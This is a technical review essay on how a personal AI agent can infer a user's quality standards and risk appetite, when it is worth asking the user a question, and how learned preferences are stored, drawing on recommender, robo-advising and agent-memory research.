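The system learns the weights g from everyone's mail and the weights w from one user's. It holds g fixed while it learns w, so w represents only how this user differs from the general pattern. A user with little history therefore gets a ranking close to the general one. The effect resembles partial pooling, although the system doesn't use Bayes' rule. A manual correction changes the weights more than an ordinary action does, and new users' weights change faster than established users'.

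Each user also has a personal threshold that s must exceed for a message to count as important. Aberdeen and colleagues found that people disagree about whether it is worse to miss an important message or to flag an unimportant one. How much mail people wanted flagged varied hugely, and the researchers could not predict it from what people did with their mail. They therefore had the system adjust the threshold when a user repeatedly marked messages as important or repeatedly marked them as unimportant. Ines's 3-to-1 cost ratio is the same sort of quantity, so her agent may not be able to infer it from her behaviour either.

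In a test on 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand, the general model alone misclassified 45%. Adding personal weights cut this to 38%, and adding personal thresholds cut it to 31%, so one number per person helped as much as a whole set of weights. These error rates are higher than they would be for mail in general, because people mostly mark messages that the system got wrong. Judged by what users did with their mail, the system was about 80% accurate.

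It is less clear how much time the feature saved. Google employees who used it spent 6% less time reading mail than colleagues who received similar amounts. *A Priority Inbox update* (Takacsi-Nagy, 2010) put the difference at 15% for typical Gmail users. Both figures compare users with non-users, who may have differed in other ways.

Priority Inbox is a precedent for the method but provides no evidence about quality bars. It also had far more data than Ines's agent will get, since many Gmail users receive tens or hundreds of messages a day.

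### What language-model agents do instead

Most agents built on language models store what they learn about a user as text rather than numbers. CIPHER stores descriptions, and TellOnce stores rules. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) introduced CLIPR, which asks the user a few questions and writes a list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold". If its accuracy drops unexpectedly, CLIPR can ask more questions and propose revised rules. It adopts them only if they do at least as well as the old ones on decisions the user has already judged.

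This check works partly like a prior, because one odd answer can't overturn rules that fit many earlier decisions. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, CLIPR adopted only 8 of 33 proposed revisions, and its accuracy was 2 to 11 percentage points higher than without the check. But the check can only accept or reject a revision, so the agent can't move 36% of the way towards a new rule.

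Rules in words can work well when the choices are simple. In a study with 30 participants, CLIPR picked the preferred option in 84.0% of kitchen scenarios like those it had learned from, against 61.4% for CIPHER. But whether a drink is cold is a yes-or-no question, while "Ines wants high quality in board papers" leaves open how high. It also doesn't show whether the rule came from one remark or a dozen corrections. Hyk and Saisubramanian leave the explicit handling of uncertainty to future work. *HabitusMem* (2026) criticises agent memory in general for recording an often-confirmed preference and a passing remark in the same form. Its own method records the evidence for each belief and the belief's scope.

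In spring 2025, Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* published parts of the profile that ChatGPT had built of the blog's author. Many of the prose entries ended with a confidence label, but every label the author had seen was "high", so the labels did not help tell entries apart. The author got the text by prompting the model and warns that some details may be invented. In 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a new system that builds a picture of the user's preferences, projects and constraints from past chats. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the score for taking preferences into account rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. Users can read a written summary and type in corrections, as OpenAI's help pages describe.

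There are exceptions. *Dynamic Affective Memory Management for Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) stores a score C for how a user feels about something, and a weight W for the evidence behind it. A new observation P of strength S changes both:

C_new = (C × W + P × S) / (W + S), and W_new = W + S

With C at 60, P at 80, W at 16 and S at 9, the new score is 67.2. This matches the normal model because the ratio of 16 to 9 equals the ratio of 1/225 to 1/400. The system tracks feelings, not standards for work, but an agent could store Ines's bar for board papers as the same two kinds of number. *Value of Information* (2026) gets its numbers by prompting a language model to estimate the probability of each possible preference from the user's history.

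However, a language model may not update such probabilities well by itself. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with 624 simulated users, each with fixed, hidden preferences about flights. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user chose. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly got 58% of new choices right after one round and 81% after five. Eight language models finished between 37% and 58%, and most hardly improved after the first round. People who took the assistant's role also did worse than the program, going from 39% to 47%.

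Those models are now old, but the study also found a remedy that may still help. Three of the smaller models reached a final accuracy of 68% to 76% when trained to imitate the Bayesian program, including its mistakes, compared with 53% to 62% when trained to imitate an assistant that always gave the right answer. This is probably because even the program's wrong guesses show what the evidence supports so far, which a correct answer can't show if the evidence doesn't yet support it. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, could read estimates of the user's preferences from the internal activations of both versions of the trained models, but those in the version trained on the program's guesses were closer to the program's own. A supplier could train this general skill once for all its customers and keep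 what the agent learns about Ines in the memory store.

Newer models still have trouble learning from accumulating evidence. In *VitaBench 2.0*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents delivery, shopping and travel tasks for 56 simulated users, whose preferences the agents had to infer from past conversations and behaviour. The best model's average score was about 0.5 out of 1. Scores generally fell over a user's first ten tasks, although more evidence should improve an estimate. Longer histories and changing preferences may explain some of the fall. But agents also often chose a popular or highly rated item over one that suited the user, which amounts to relying on a prior about people in general.

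Models also err in the other direction by treating a doubtful preference as certain. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, replied to simulated users. When a preference was well established, 83.1% of replies handled it in a way that human raters generally preferred. When the evidence was ambiguous, only 36.9% did, mostly because the models acted on the preference anyway. Yet when the models only had to choose among four ready-made replies, two of them suitable, they chose a suitable one in 82.4% of the ambiguous cases. Adding a structured history of the user's preferences to the prompt did not reliably improve the replies the models wrote themselves.

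A note that Ines's bar is "74, give or take 8" might therefore have little effect on what the model does. It is probably safer for an ordinary program to keep the estimate, calculate the target of 79.5, and give the model only the target.

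## Estimating a person's risk appetite

Ines's risk appetite is harder to estimate than her quality bar, because she can't see from a result how much risk the agent took to get it. She can read a board paper and notice that the summary is thin. But if the agent skips a test before a release and the export button works, she sees the same result as if it had run the test. The agent can learn from her approval only that she accepts releases that work.

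Bad outcomes are also rare, so a run of good ones is weak evidence that the agent took an acceptable risk. If the agent skips the test on all five of Ines's releases, with a 5% chance each time of breaking something, there is a 77% chance that all five go well. With a 20% risk each time, which is probably far more than she would accept, the chance is still 33%. When a release does break, Ines will complain even if she would have taken the same 5% chance herself, so her complaint doesn't show that the agent made a bad decision.

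An agent that always runs the test also learns nothing about her risk appetite, only that she tolerates the delay. It needs to see how she reacts to a risk she knows about before either of them knows the outcome.

### Skipping a test

Suppose that skipping a test saves three hours but may cause a repair that takes twenty. One simple model of Ines's choice is that she accepts a risk if

mean gain − (g/2) × variance > 0

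The variance measures how much the possible outcomes differ. The number g is her risk aversion, so a higher g means a smaller risk appetite. If g is zero, she cares only about the average outcome.

With a 5% chance of a repair, the mean gain is 3 − 0.05 × 20 = 2 hours. The variance is 0.05 × 0.95 × 20², or 19. She accepts if 2 − 9.5g is positive, so g must be below about 0.21. The table shows the same calculation for other chances of a repair. The turning point is the value of g at which she would be indifferent.

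| Chance of a repair | Mean gain (hours) | Variance | Turning point for g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6 | 7.8 | 0.66 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 19.0 | 0.21 |
| 7% | 1.6 | 26.0 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 36.0 | 0.056 |
| 15% | 0 | 51.0 | 0 |

If Ines accepts the risk at 5% and refuses it at 10%, her g lies between 0.056 and 0.21. At 7% the turning point is about 0.12, which falls inside that range, so her two decisions don't show whether she would accept that risk. The agent could run the test to be safe, or it could ask her. Her answer would narrow the range to 0.056–0.12 if she accepts or 0.12–0.21 if she refuses.

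The same two decisions do settle some cases that look different. Suppose another shortcut also saves three hours but has a 0.5% chance of causing a 200-hour repair. The mean gain is again 2 hours, but the variance is 199, so she would accept only if g were below 0.02. The two decisions already rule that out, so the agent can predict that she would decline, if her g is the same for large and small losses.

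These limits are exact only if Ines is perfectly consistent. If she isn't, the agent can use a logistic curve, as it can for her quality bar.

### Learning from an investor's choices

The most developed mathematics for learning one person's risk aversion comes from automated investment advice. Robo-advisers, programs that manage a client's savings, usually assess risk tolerance with an online questionnaire. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) questions how well this works, citing a study in which six standard questionnaires gave only weakly correlated results for the same investors.

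In their model, the adviser observes choices instead. Each month it either picks a portfolio itself or asks the client to pick one, which costs her time. The client values a portfolio at its expected return minus θ times its variance, so θ plays the role of g/2. She has a different θ in each state of the market, such as calm or volatile. Her choices vary around the one that suits her, but the model assumes that she is right on average. Each portfolio is the best choice for exactly one θ, so the adviser can work out a reading of θ from every choice she makes. After the nth choice in a given market state, it updates its estimate for that state:

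new estimate = old estimate + (reading − old estimate)/n

The estimate of the client's risk appetite is a running average. The adviser asks the client a fixed number of times in each state and then acts alone. Asking too rarely leaves it investing on a poor estimate, while asking too often wastes the client's time.

Alsabah and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this method comes close to the best possible policy in all but a limited number of periods. The number of questions needed grows with the variance of the client's mistakes. Their general guarantee is very conservative. For mistakes as large as those in their simulation, it requires roughly 25,000 questions per market state to find θ to the nearest 0.1 with 95% probability.

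The simulation estimated θ from five choices. The true values ranged from 2.2, for a client who should hold only stocks, to 8.3, for one who should hold 20% in stocks. A single choice could be off by as much as 3, and averaging five leaves a typical error of about 0.8. This rough estimate was enough for the adviser to do almost as well within two years as one that knew θ from the start. The adviser even did better than simulated clients who chose every portfolio themselves with no penalty for the time it took, because averaging removed some of their mistakes.

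This last result suggests that several of Ines's release decisions together may reflect her risk appetite better than the latest one alone. It doesn't justify her agent overruling her when she refuses a risk today.

### When frequent contact makes the estimate worse

Averaging works only if the client's errors cancel out. Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, consider a client whose errors follow the market. Their adviser maximises expected return minus (γ/2) times the variance, the same rule as for Ines with γ in place of g. The client's true γ changes with her age, the economy and events in her life. The adviser can calculate the effects of age and the economy, but it learns about the events only when it contacts her. What she then reports is

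reported γ = true γ × exp(−β × average surprise in monthly returns since the last contact)

β measures how strongly recent returns affect the γ she reports. If β is 4 and market returns have exceeded expectations by two percentage points a month, she reports a γ that is 8% too low. The adviser uses the reported number until their next contact, adjusting it only for her age and the economy.

Frequent contact keeps the adviser informed about changes in the client's life, but it also makes each of her reports depend on only a month or two of returns. Over longer intervals, unexpected returns average out. Capponi and colleagues prove, using an approximate measure of error, that when both effects are present there is exactly one best interval between contacts. It is longer for clients who react strongly to the market and shorter for those whose circumstances change often. The adviser should be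 in constant contact if the market does not bias the client's reports, and should ask only at the start if her circumstances never change.

With values from their examples (β of 4, annual market volatility of 20%, and a 5% chance each month of an event that changes γ), their formula gives an average error in the client's estimated risk tolerance of about 18% with monthly contact, 12% with contact every four months, and 18% again with yearly contact. Some firms already discourage clients from changing their risk score often. Wealthfront, a large robo-adviser, allowed only one change a month.

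Similarly, if an agent asked Ines about her appetite for risk several times in the week after a release broke the expenses tool, her answers would probably all be too cautious.

But it's hard to say what counts as a bias. Capponi and colleagues assume that a client's true γ doesn't depend on her mood, and they treat some of her caution in recessions as real. In their ten-year simulations, even this real caution lowered average returns. Keeping the share of stocks constant returned 88% on average, with a somewhat wider spread of outcomes, while cutting it by 30% in recessions returned 74%. They suggest that an adviser show clients such figures and encourage them to keep a constant share. Ines's agent has no comparable figures to persuade her that her caution after a failure is a mistake.

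### Scoring one recommendation at a time

Choosing a whole portfolio is a lot of work for a client. *PreFER* (Wang and Wong, 2026) asks her only to score a recommendation before the investment's performance is known, and to say whether it is too conservative or too aggressive.

In the main version of the model, the client divides her money between cash and one stock, which rises or falls by known amounts with known probabilities. Her utility from wealth x is −exp(−γx), a standard form in which a higher γ again means more risk aversion. Each γ has one best amount to hold in the stock. In one of the paper's examples, that amount is almost exactly 5/γ, so a client with a γ of 5 should hold about 1 unit and a client with a γ of 7 should hold about 0.7.

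The model also assumes that the client would consider a range of amounts around the best one, and that the amounts nearest to it are the most likely. Her score is the likelihood of the recommended amount given her true γ, divided by its likelihood given the adviser's guess. Wang and Wong scale this so that a correct guess scores 100%, and they interpret the result as the probability that she accepts the recommendation. The score falls steadily as the guess moves away from her true γ in either direction. A score of 80%, for example, usually fits two values of γ, one above the guess and one below. The adviser can work out which is right from her remark that the advice was too conservative or too aggressive.

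If she scored without error, a single score would therefore reveal γ exactly. If her scores contain errors, the adviser can either replace its guess with the value implied by her latest score or average the values implied by all her scores so far. Replacing the guess takes 1/p attempts on average, where p is the chance that one noisy score implies a value close enough for her to accept. With averaging, the probability that she accepts approaches 100% as the number of scores, n, grows, and the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

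In one pair of simulated runs, random shocks sometimes made the client's scores less reliable. When the adviser used only the latest score, it reached 99.4% on its fourth recommendation but dropped to 43.1% on the fifth and was at 67.1% on the ninth. When it used the average, it climbed more slowly, to 90.6% on the fourth, and reached 99.7% on the ninth.

The evidence for all three methods comes from mathematical proof and calculation or simulation, not from real clients. Wang and Wong also assume that scoring errors average to zero, so their method cannot correct for the market moods that Capponi and colleagues describe. Still, Wang and Wong's form of feedback is the easiest to apply to Ines's case. Before a release, her agent could write "I plan to skip the long test, which saves three hours and leaves about a 5% chance of a twenty-hour repair", and she could reply "too risky" in a few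 seconds.

### From portfolios to office work

In the investment models, the adviser knows what each choice might pay and how likely each outcome is. Alsabah and colleagues state that their adviser is uncertain about the client but not about the market. An agent preparing a release has at best a rough idea of the chance of failure, and the harm a failure would do is uncertain too. A broken export button may take an hour to fix or may hold up everyone's expenses for a week.

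Errors in these numbers cause errors in the estimate of g. Suppose the agent thinks skipping the test carries a 5% risk, but Ines thinks the risk is 2%. If she agrees to skip it, the agent concludes that her g is below 0.21, but her decision shows only that it is below 0.66. Now suppose the agent thinks a risk is 10%, and Ines refuses it because she thinks it is 15%. Her refusal shows nothing about her risk appetite, because at 15% even someone with a g of zero has nothing to gain.

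Stating the chance and size of the possible loss in the message reduces this problem, because Ines and the agent then consider the same gamble. But if the agent always understates risks and Ines relies on its figures, she ends up taking larger risks than she meant to. If she judged the risks herself, the agent would also overestimate her caution, and the two errors would partly cancel.

Portfolios can also vary by small amounts, so one choice gives an estimate of θ, whereas Ines's yes or no to a release gives only a limit. Her agent can learn more from one decision by offering an option in between. Suppose a short test takes one hour instead of three and leaves a 2% chance of a repair, while skipping the test leaves a 5% chance. By the same rule, Ines should choose the short test if her g is between 0.07 and 0.41, so choosing it gives both a lower and an upper limit.

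The last difference is that investors gain and lose money, whereas a wrong figure in a board paper embarrasses Ines and makes people trust her less, and nobody knows how to convert that into hours. An agent could still learn from her decisions which risks she refuses in board papers, but it couldn't use the formula to compare them with the risks she accepts in releases.

### One appetite or several?

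Whether an agent should compare a person's choices across different kinds of risk depends on whether people have a general attitude to risk. *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale* (Weber, Blais and Betz, 2002) presents a questionnaire on financial, health, recreational, ethical and social risks. American undergraduates rated how likely they were to do things such as co-sign a loan for a friend or try bungee jumping. Those who said they were likely to take risks in one domain did not consistently say so in the others.

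They also asked how risky and how beneficial people thought each activity was. Differences between domains seemed to come from these perceptions rather than from different attitudes to perceived risk. Weber and colleagues cite earlier research with a similar result, in which entrepreneurs differed from other managers mainly in seeing their risks as smaller. If the same is true of Ines, she may accept a risky release because she can undo it and so sees little danger, even though her attitude to perceived danger is the same as it is for a board paper. An agent that fitted a separate g to each kind of task would be recording her beliefs about the risks as well as her appetite, and its estimate would be wrong as soon as those beliefs changed.

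Later research found a general component too. As *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* recounts, Frey and colleagues (2017) compared 39 measures of risk-taking. The measures were only weakly correlated with one another, at 0.03 to 0.20 on average, but statistical modelling still revealed one factor underlying them. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, this general factor accounted for 61% of the explained variance, and seven narrower factors, including one for occupational risk, accounted for the rest. When 109 participants took the tests again after six months, the general factor had a reliability of 0.85 (1 would be perfect), higher than that of the behavioural measures.

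*Beyond money* reached a similar conclusion with the scale that Weber and colleagues developed. Adding a general factor to a model with separate domains raised an index of fit from 0.56 to 0.87, where 1 is a perfect fit, though the paper still rated the fit as poor. Separate domains also have current support. *HEXACO Personality Traits and Risky Choices in Hypothetical Financial Lotteries* (2026) cites findings that extreme-sports enthusiasts are not especially prone to financial or health risks.

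These results are compatible if a general tendency exists but shows up clearly only when researchers combine many measures. Ines's agent has only a handful of decisions, and the correlations are low, so her refusal of one risk in a board paper should change its estimate for releases only slightly, as in partial pooling. Her private investments would probably be a poor guide too, since Weber and colleagues report that managers treat company money differently from their own. But the research compared broad areas of life, such as traffic, health and work. It didn't test whether a manager's appetite differs between two kinds of office task, so how much the agent should carry over from one to the other is still a guess.

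Some agents already adjust to a person's attitude to risk. *PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds a profile from a user's chat history, including health, personality and emotional state. It combines the profile with the current request to produce a risk score from 0 to 100, which determines whether the agent goes ahead, adds safeguards or refuses. The test set has about 2,900 cases, most of them written by GPT-4o. The system is meant to protect people from harm, such as an impulsive user who asks for investment advice, so its threshold depends partly on what would be safe for the user, whereas Ines's risk appetite is the level of risk she is willing to accept.

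## When to ask the assigner instead of inferring

Suppose the agent doesn't know whether Ines would rather send an internal note with a detail missing or wait for the detail. Asking her takes 2 minutes of her time. If the agent guesses, it has a 25% chance of being wrong, and she loses 6 minutes when it is. Guessing therefore takes 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 minutes of her time on average, which is less than asking takes, so the agent should guess if there is only one note.

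But Ines will need more notes, and the answer will help with those too. Suppose she assigns eight in all, and the answer becomes 10% less useful with each one because later notes differ more from this one and she may change her mind. The answer then saves

1.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁷) = 1.5 × 5.70 ≈ 8.5 minutes

so asking leaves her about 6.5 minutes better off. It already pays with two notes, because 1.5 + 1.35 is more than 2.

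This calculation assumes the agent never finds out it guessed wrong. If Ines always corrects the first bad note and the agent learns from that, guessing takes only 1.5 minutes of her time on average over all eight notes, and the question isn't worth asking. The table shows the cases in between, assuming one correction is enough.

| Chance that Ines corrects a wrong guess | Average loss from guessing over eight notes (minutes) |
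|---|---|
| 0% | 8.5 |
| 25% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 2.7 |
| 75% | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1.5 |

Asking is worthwhile only if the assigner would correct a wrong guess less than about 72% of the time. The agent should therefore save its questions for things she rarely corrects, such as unnecessary checking that she can't see or a risk that happened to turn out well. It can learn her taste in wording from her edits.

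### Counting later tasks

Methods for deciding whether to ask often count only the current task. In *Value of Information*, the agent drafts a few questions, generates plausible replies to each, and estimates how much better its best action would be, on average, after a reply. It subtracts a penalty for asking, then asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive. It repeats this until no question has a positive result or it reaches a limit. An agent that followed this rule would never ask Ines about her notes, because asking would be a net loss of half a minute each time.

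The idea of counting later benefits is older than language-model agents. In *Principles of Lifelong Learning for Predictive User Modeling*, Kapoor and Horvitz (2007) applied it to BusyBody, a program that learns to predict how disruptive it would be to interrupt its user. Their version keeps collecting information from the user over a long period and weighs the burden of collecting each new piece against its long-term benefit.

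Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, do the same for agents that book travel, shop and schedule meetings. If an answer helps equally with every task that uses it, asking pays when

expected number of later tasks that use the answer > cost of asking / gain per task

The cost covers the user's effort and a charge for the personal information that the answer reveals. In their example, a question about seat preference costs 0.15 and the answer improves each flight booking by 0.05, so the agent should ask if it expects to use the answer more than three times. Their method, Active Preference Acquisition (APA), has four steps:

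1. A language model picks up to ten unknown items from a fixed list of things the agent could learn about a user, and writes a question for each.
2. The model estimates from the user's history how likely each of 16 kinds of task is to come up. A program multiplies these probabilities by the number of tasks still to come.
3. The program solves three sample tasks of each kind with and without the answer to each question. Since it doesn't know the answer, it averages over the possible ones. An item's value is its average gain on each kind of task times the expected number of such tasks, added up over all 16 kinds.
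4. The program subtracts the costs and asks the question with the most value per unit of asking cost. It recalculates after every answer, because one answer can make another redundant, and stops when no affordable question is worth its cost.

Wang and colleagues tested APA on 180 simulated users, each with 27 attributes, about half of them unknown to the agent at the start. Each task scores between 0 and 1, so the maximum for ten tasks is 10.

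| Policy | Questions per user | Score on ten tasks | Score after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |
| Ask what a language model ranks as most worth knowing | 11.3 | 7.08 | 5.63 |
| Count only the current task | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| APA | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| Ideal policy that knows the answers and the future | 2.1 | 7.27 | 7.06 |

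APA's lead over the current-task rule grew from about zero on a single task to 0.18 over 20 tasks, but this lead was small and could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The lead was clearer, at 0.26 over 20 tasks (p = 0.02), among the 120 users who had at least one preference worth asking about only because it would be used repeatedly. Such preferences made up 34.4% of those worth learning. APA learned 80.3% of them, while the current-task rule learned 5.1%.

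Learning more of them is not necessarily better, however. The ideal policy learned only 44.9% but gained more from them than APA did, and it never needed to learn one before the first task that used it. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) proposes that agents ask for reusable information even when the current task doesn't need it, but this result suggests that they can usually wait. Ines's agent could wait to ask about board papers until she assigns one, as long as it considers how the answer would help with later papers when deciding whether to ask. She would probably find the question easier to answer then.

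The language model was poor at deciding for itself what to ask. It learned every irrelevant fact the researchers had planted, such as a favourite colour, and the user would have been better off if it had asked nothing. Its forecasts of future tasks didn't help either, since APA did just as well when it assumed all 16 kinds of task were equally likely. An agent might therefore need only a rough idea of how many more notes Ines will assign, although the benchmark's tasks may have been unusually regular.

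The simulated users never corrected the agent's work, so the test resembles the first row of Ines's table, where questions are most useful. The researchers also chose the costs themselves, and the language model was small.

### Questions before acting, corrections afterwards

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, tested questions and corrections together. Their system, PAHF, works through three steps for each task:

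1. It searches its memory store for relevant preferences. If the request is ambiguous and the store doesn't settle it, the agent asks one question and saves the answer before acting.
2. It acts on the request, the preferences it retrieved and any answer it has just received.
3. If the result is wrong, the user says so. A language model decides whether the comment contains personal information and, if it does, summarises it as a note. The note updates the most similar existing one, or becomes a new entry if none is similar enough.

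The researchers used two test settings. In one, a simulated robot fetched and put away objects in homes and offices for 40 simulated users, whose preferences depended on the situation. For example, one user usually wanted black coffee but preferred herbal tea when drowsy. In the other, an agent shopped for 20 simulated users. It had to choose one of three products or buy nothing, and a product was acceptable only if all its features were acceptable.

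Each experiment had four phases. In the first, the agent started with an empty memory store and learned from feedback. In the second, it handled new tasks without feedback. The users' preferences changed in the third phase, and the agent could learn again. In the fourth, it was tested on the new preferences without feedback. The table gives the percentage of test tasks that agents completed correctly.

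| Agent | Robot, original preferences | Robot, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

Removing questions lowered PAHF's performance by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points, while removing corrections lowered it by 6.9 to 33.1. An agent that could only ask questions stopped asking once it was confident in a note, even if the note was out of date. After preferences changed, this agent did worse in the robot setting than an agent with no memory, but not in the shopping setting.

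These scores understate the value of asking questions, because the tests came after the agents had finished learning. Agents that could ask made fewer mistakes during the first tasks, while those that relied on corrections could learn only after making a mistake. Early mistakes matter a lot for Ines's board papers, since she has assigned only four.

Liang and colleagues also prove that if the agent asks k questions, each with m possible answers that divide the possibilities evenly, its chance of being wrong falls to at most 1/mᵏ. Two questions with three options each would leave at most a one-in-nine chance of error. They also prove that when requests are unambiguous, an agent that learns from corrections makes at most one mistake each time the user's preferences change. If the agent ignores corrections, its mistakes grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

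The proofs assume that users answer truthfully and correct every mistake in enough detail to show what they wanted. The simulated users were similarly reliable, which favours learning from corrections as much as Wang and colleagues' test favours asking questions. Ines corrects some mistakes and lets others pass, so her agent needs to ask questions as well as learn from her corrections.

### Turning a conversation into rules

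CLIPR, the system by Hyk and Saisubramanian that stores preferences as written rules, asks its first questions in a single conversation before it starts work. It begins with about ten example requests, each with several possible actions but no indication of which the user prefers. A language model looks for differences between the actions that the conversation hasn't yet settled, such as whether a drink is hot or cold, and asks about one of them. It continues until it determines that it has enough information or reaches a limit, which was ten questions in most simulations and five in the study with people.

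The model then writes the rules. For example, one user said they were on a diet and preferred fruit to chips, and CLIPR wrote a rule to choose healthier snacks over indulgent ones when both are available. The researchers compared this with GATE, an earlier method that holds a similar conversation but puts the transcript in the prompt. In the study with people, GATE chose the preferred action in 69.5% of familiar kitchen scenarios, compared with 84.0% for CLIPR. In less familiar scenarios the difference almost disappeared, at 85.3% against 87.3%.

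The same method could cover Ines's soft requirements if somebody wrote example tasks whose options differed in speed, thoroughness or risk. A dozen invented requests for notes and releases would let the agent learn something about her trade-offs before it made a mistake on a real request.

Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay stable, and kept them fixed in the study with people. If preferences changed, CLIPR's safeguards could stop it from adapting. CLIPR considers asking again when its accuracy on a batch of decisions falls more than 1.5 standard deviations below its average so far. It adopts a revised rule only if the rule does at least as well as the old one on the decisions since the last revision.

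Suppose CLIPR's accuracy is steady for eight batches, then drops to a lower steady level when Ines changes her mind about something. The first three low batches are unusual enough for CLIPR to consider asking her a question. But the correct new rule conflicts with her decisions from before the change, which still outnumber the later ones, so CLIPR rejects it. By the fourth low batch, the average has fallen and the spread has widened so much that low accuracy no longer counts as unusual, and CLIPR stops asking. It would have needed eight low batches before it could accept the new rule.

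### When answers mislead

Ines may not know her own quality bar. If the agent asks how carefully it should check internal notes, she might say "very carefully", even though she regularly sends notes with typos. Her answer may describe how she would like to work, or how she felt after the last mistake. In the study of CLIPR, 96.7% of participants agreed that the rules accurately represented their preferences, but people can agree with a rule they don't follow.

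The agent can still use an imperfect answer. In the example of the eight notes, the question is worth asking if the answer prevents at least a quarter of the expected loss. But the agent should treat the answer as more uncertain evidence of Ines's standards and keep watching for corrections. It could also ask about a specific choice, such as "Shall I send this now without the hotel limit, or wait until tomorrow for the figure?" Ines can picture both results, and her answer settles the current task even if it is a poor guide to later ones.

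An answer can also make the result worse. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, so all four attempts failed. An agent that followed the original request without asking succeeded. Overall, asking helped four models and hurt five. When an agent asked about a missing requirement, it went on to meet that requirement in 14 of 20 cases on tasks that required an action, but in only 10 of 33 on tasks that required finding information.

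Current agents seldom ask too much by default. On the information tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question in more than 5% of cases, at 23.0% and 11.8%. But in *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a phone, requiring a round of questions before each task led to more unnecessary questions, although it improved personalization. Agents given more of the user's history asked fewer questions, and a larger share of those questions were necessary. The extra history hardly helped with preferences that only a question could reveal, though.

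It may be better to tell the agent what the user's time is worth. In *LHAW* (2026), agents asked roughly one question per attempt when the missing information was critical and the user was a supervisor who had told them not to guess. They asked roughly one question every five attempts when the missing information was harmless and the user was a busy executive. Each question improved the result more when the user was busier.

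Even a good question becomes a burden if the agent has to repeat it. If the agent asked Ines one 2-minute question on each of her 21 tasks and kept none of the answers, the questions would take 42 minutes of her time, while guessing on every task would lose about 32 minutes.

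## How the learned requirements are stored and found again

Suppose Ines deletes the forecast from the lease paper and replies "I can't defend this number, take it out". Two weeks later she opens a new session and types "write up the pension change for the board". The agent should leave shaky figures out of the pension paper too. To do that, it must have stored something from her correction and have it in its input when it starts writing. The table shows what happens to the correction in five designs.

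| Design | What remains of the correction | What the agent can lose | Cost | Can Ines read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history with similarity search | Her words, the draft and her edit | Nothing from the record, but the search may miss it | A search for each message | Yes, as long transcripts |
| Extracted notes with similarity search | A sentence such as "Ines removed the lease forecast" | Her reason, if the note records only the event | A model call to write notes, plus the searches | Yes, as a list |
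| File read in full | A line under "board papers": "no figures she can't defend" | Details, when the model shortens the file | The whole file in every session's input | Yes, and she can edit it |
| Trained short summary | A phrase in a description of her | Whatever doesn't fit | Training once for all users, then regular rewriting | Yes |
| Changes to a reward model or weights | Slightly different numbers | The occasion and her reason | Training for each person | No |

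### Similarity search finds topics

A similarity search, like the first step of CIPHER, compares vectors and returns the stored texts whose vectors are closest to that of the new message. Texts on the same subject have similar vectors, so the search works well for facts. If Ines asks when the warehouse lease ends, both her question and the stored answer mention the lease.

Her correction has no such link to the next task. The request for a pension paper resembles earlier messages about pensions and board meetings, but "I can't defend this number, take it out" mentions neither. People often express a standard by reacting to a piece of work, using words like "this" and "it" that mean little without the work. The search might even return the old lease draft with its forecast but not her objection to it.

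CIPHER reduces this problem by storing each preference with the task that led to it, so the agent can find the preference however the correction was worded. But it still compares tasks by their content, and a board paper about a lease has little content in common with one about a pension. If the agent labelled each correction with the kind of task, such as "board paper", it could find the correction by looking up that label.

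OpenAI's *Context Engineering for Personalization*, a developer guide, also recommends against similarity search for its example travel-booking agent. It argues that retrieval treats past interactions as loosely related documents, so it depends on how the user phrases things and tends to miss exceptions. The guide's agent instead reads a complete record of the user's preferences at the start of each session.

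### MemPABench

Li and colleagues tested both approaches with their benchmark, MemPABench. Each of its four simulated users works with an agent for 99 sessions. In 94 of them, the agent carries out tasks with 83 tools and sees how the user reacts. The other five replay scripted events that change the user's mind. The benchmark covers 14 interaction preferences, each with one setting for work and one for private life, for a total of 28 settings per user.

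The users never name the setting they want, and automatic checks block messages that do, so the agent has to infer it from their reactions. Each setting comes up in at least three sessions. After the last session, the agent takes a short test on each setting, in which it must choose one explicitly with access to its memory store but not the old conversations. Li and colleagues ran every test three times with each of four models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

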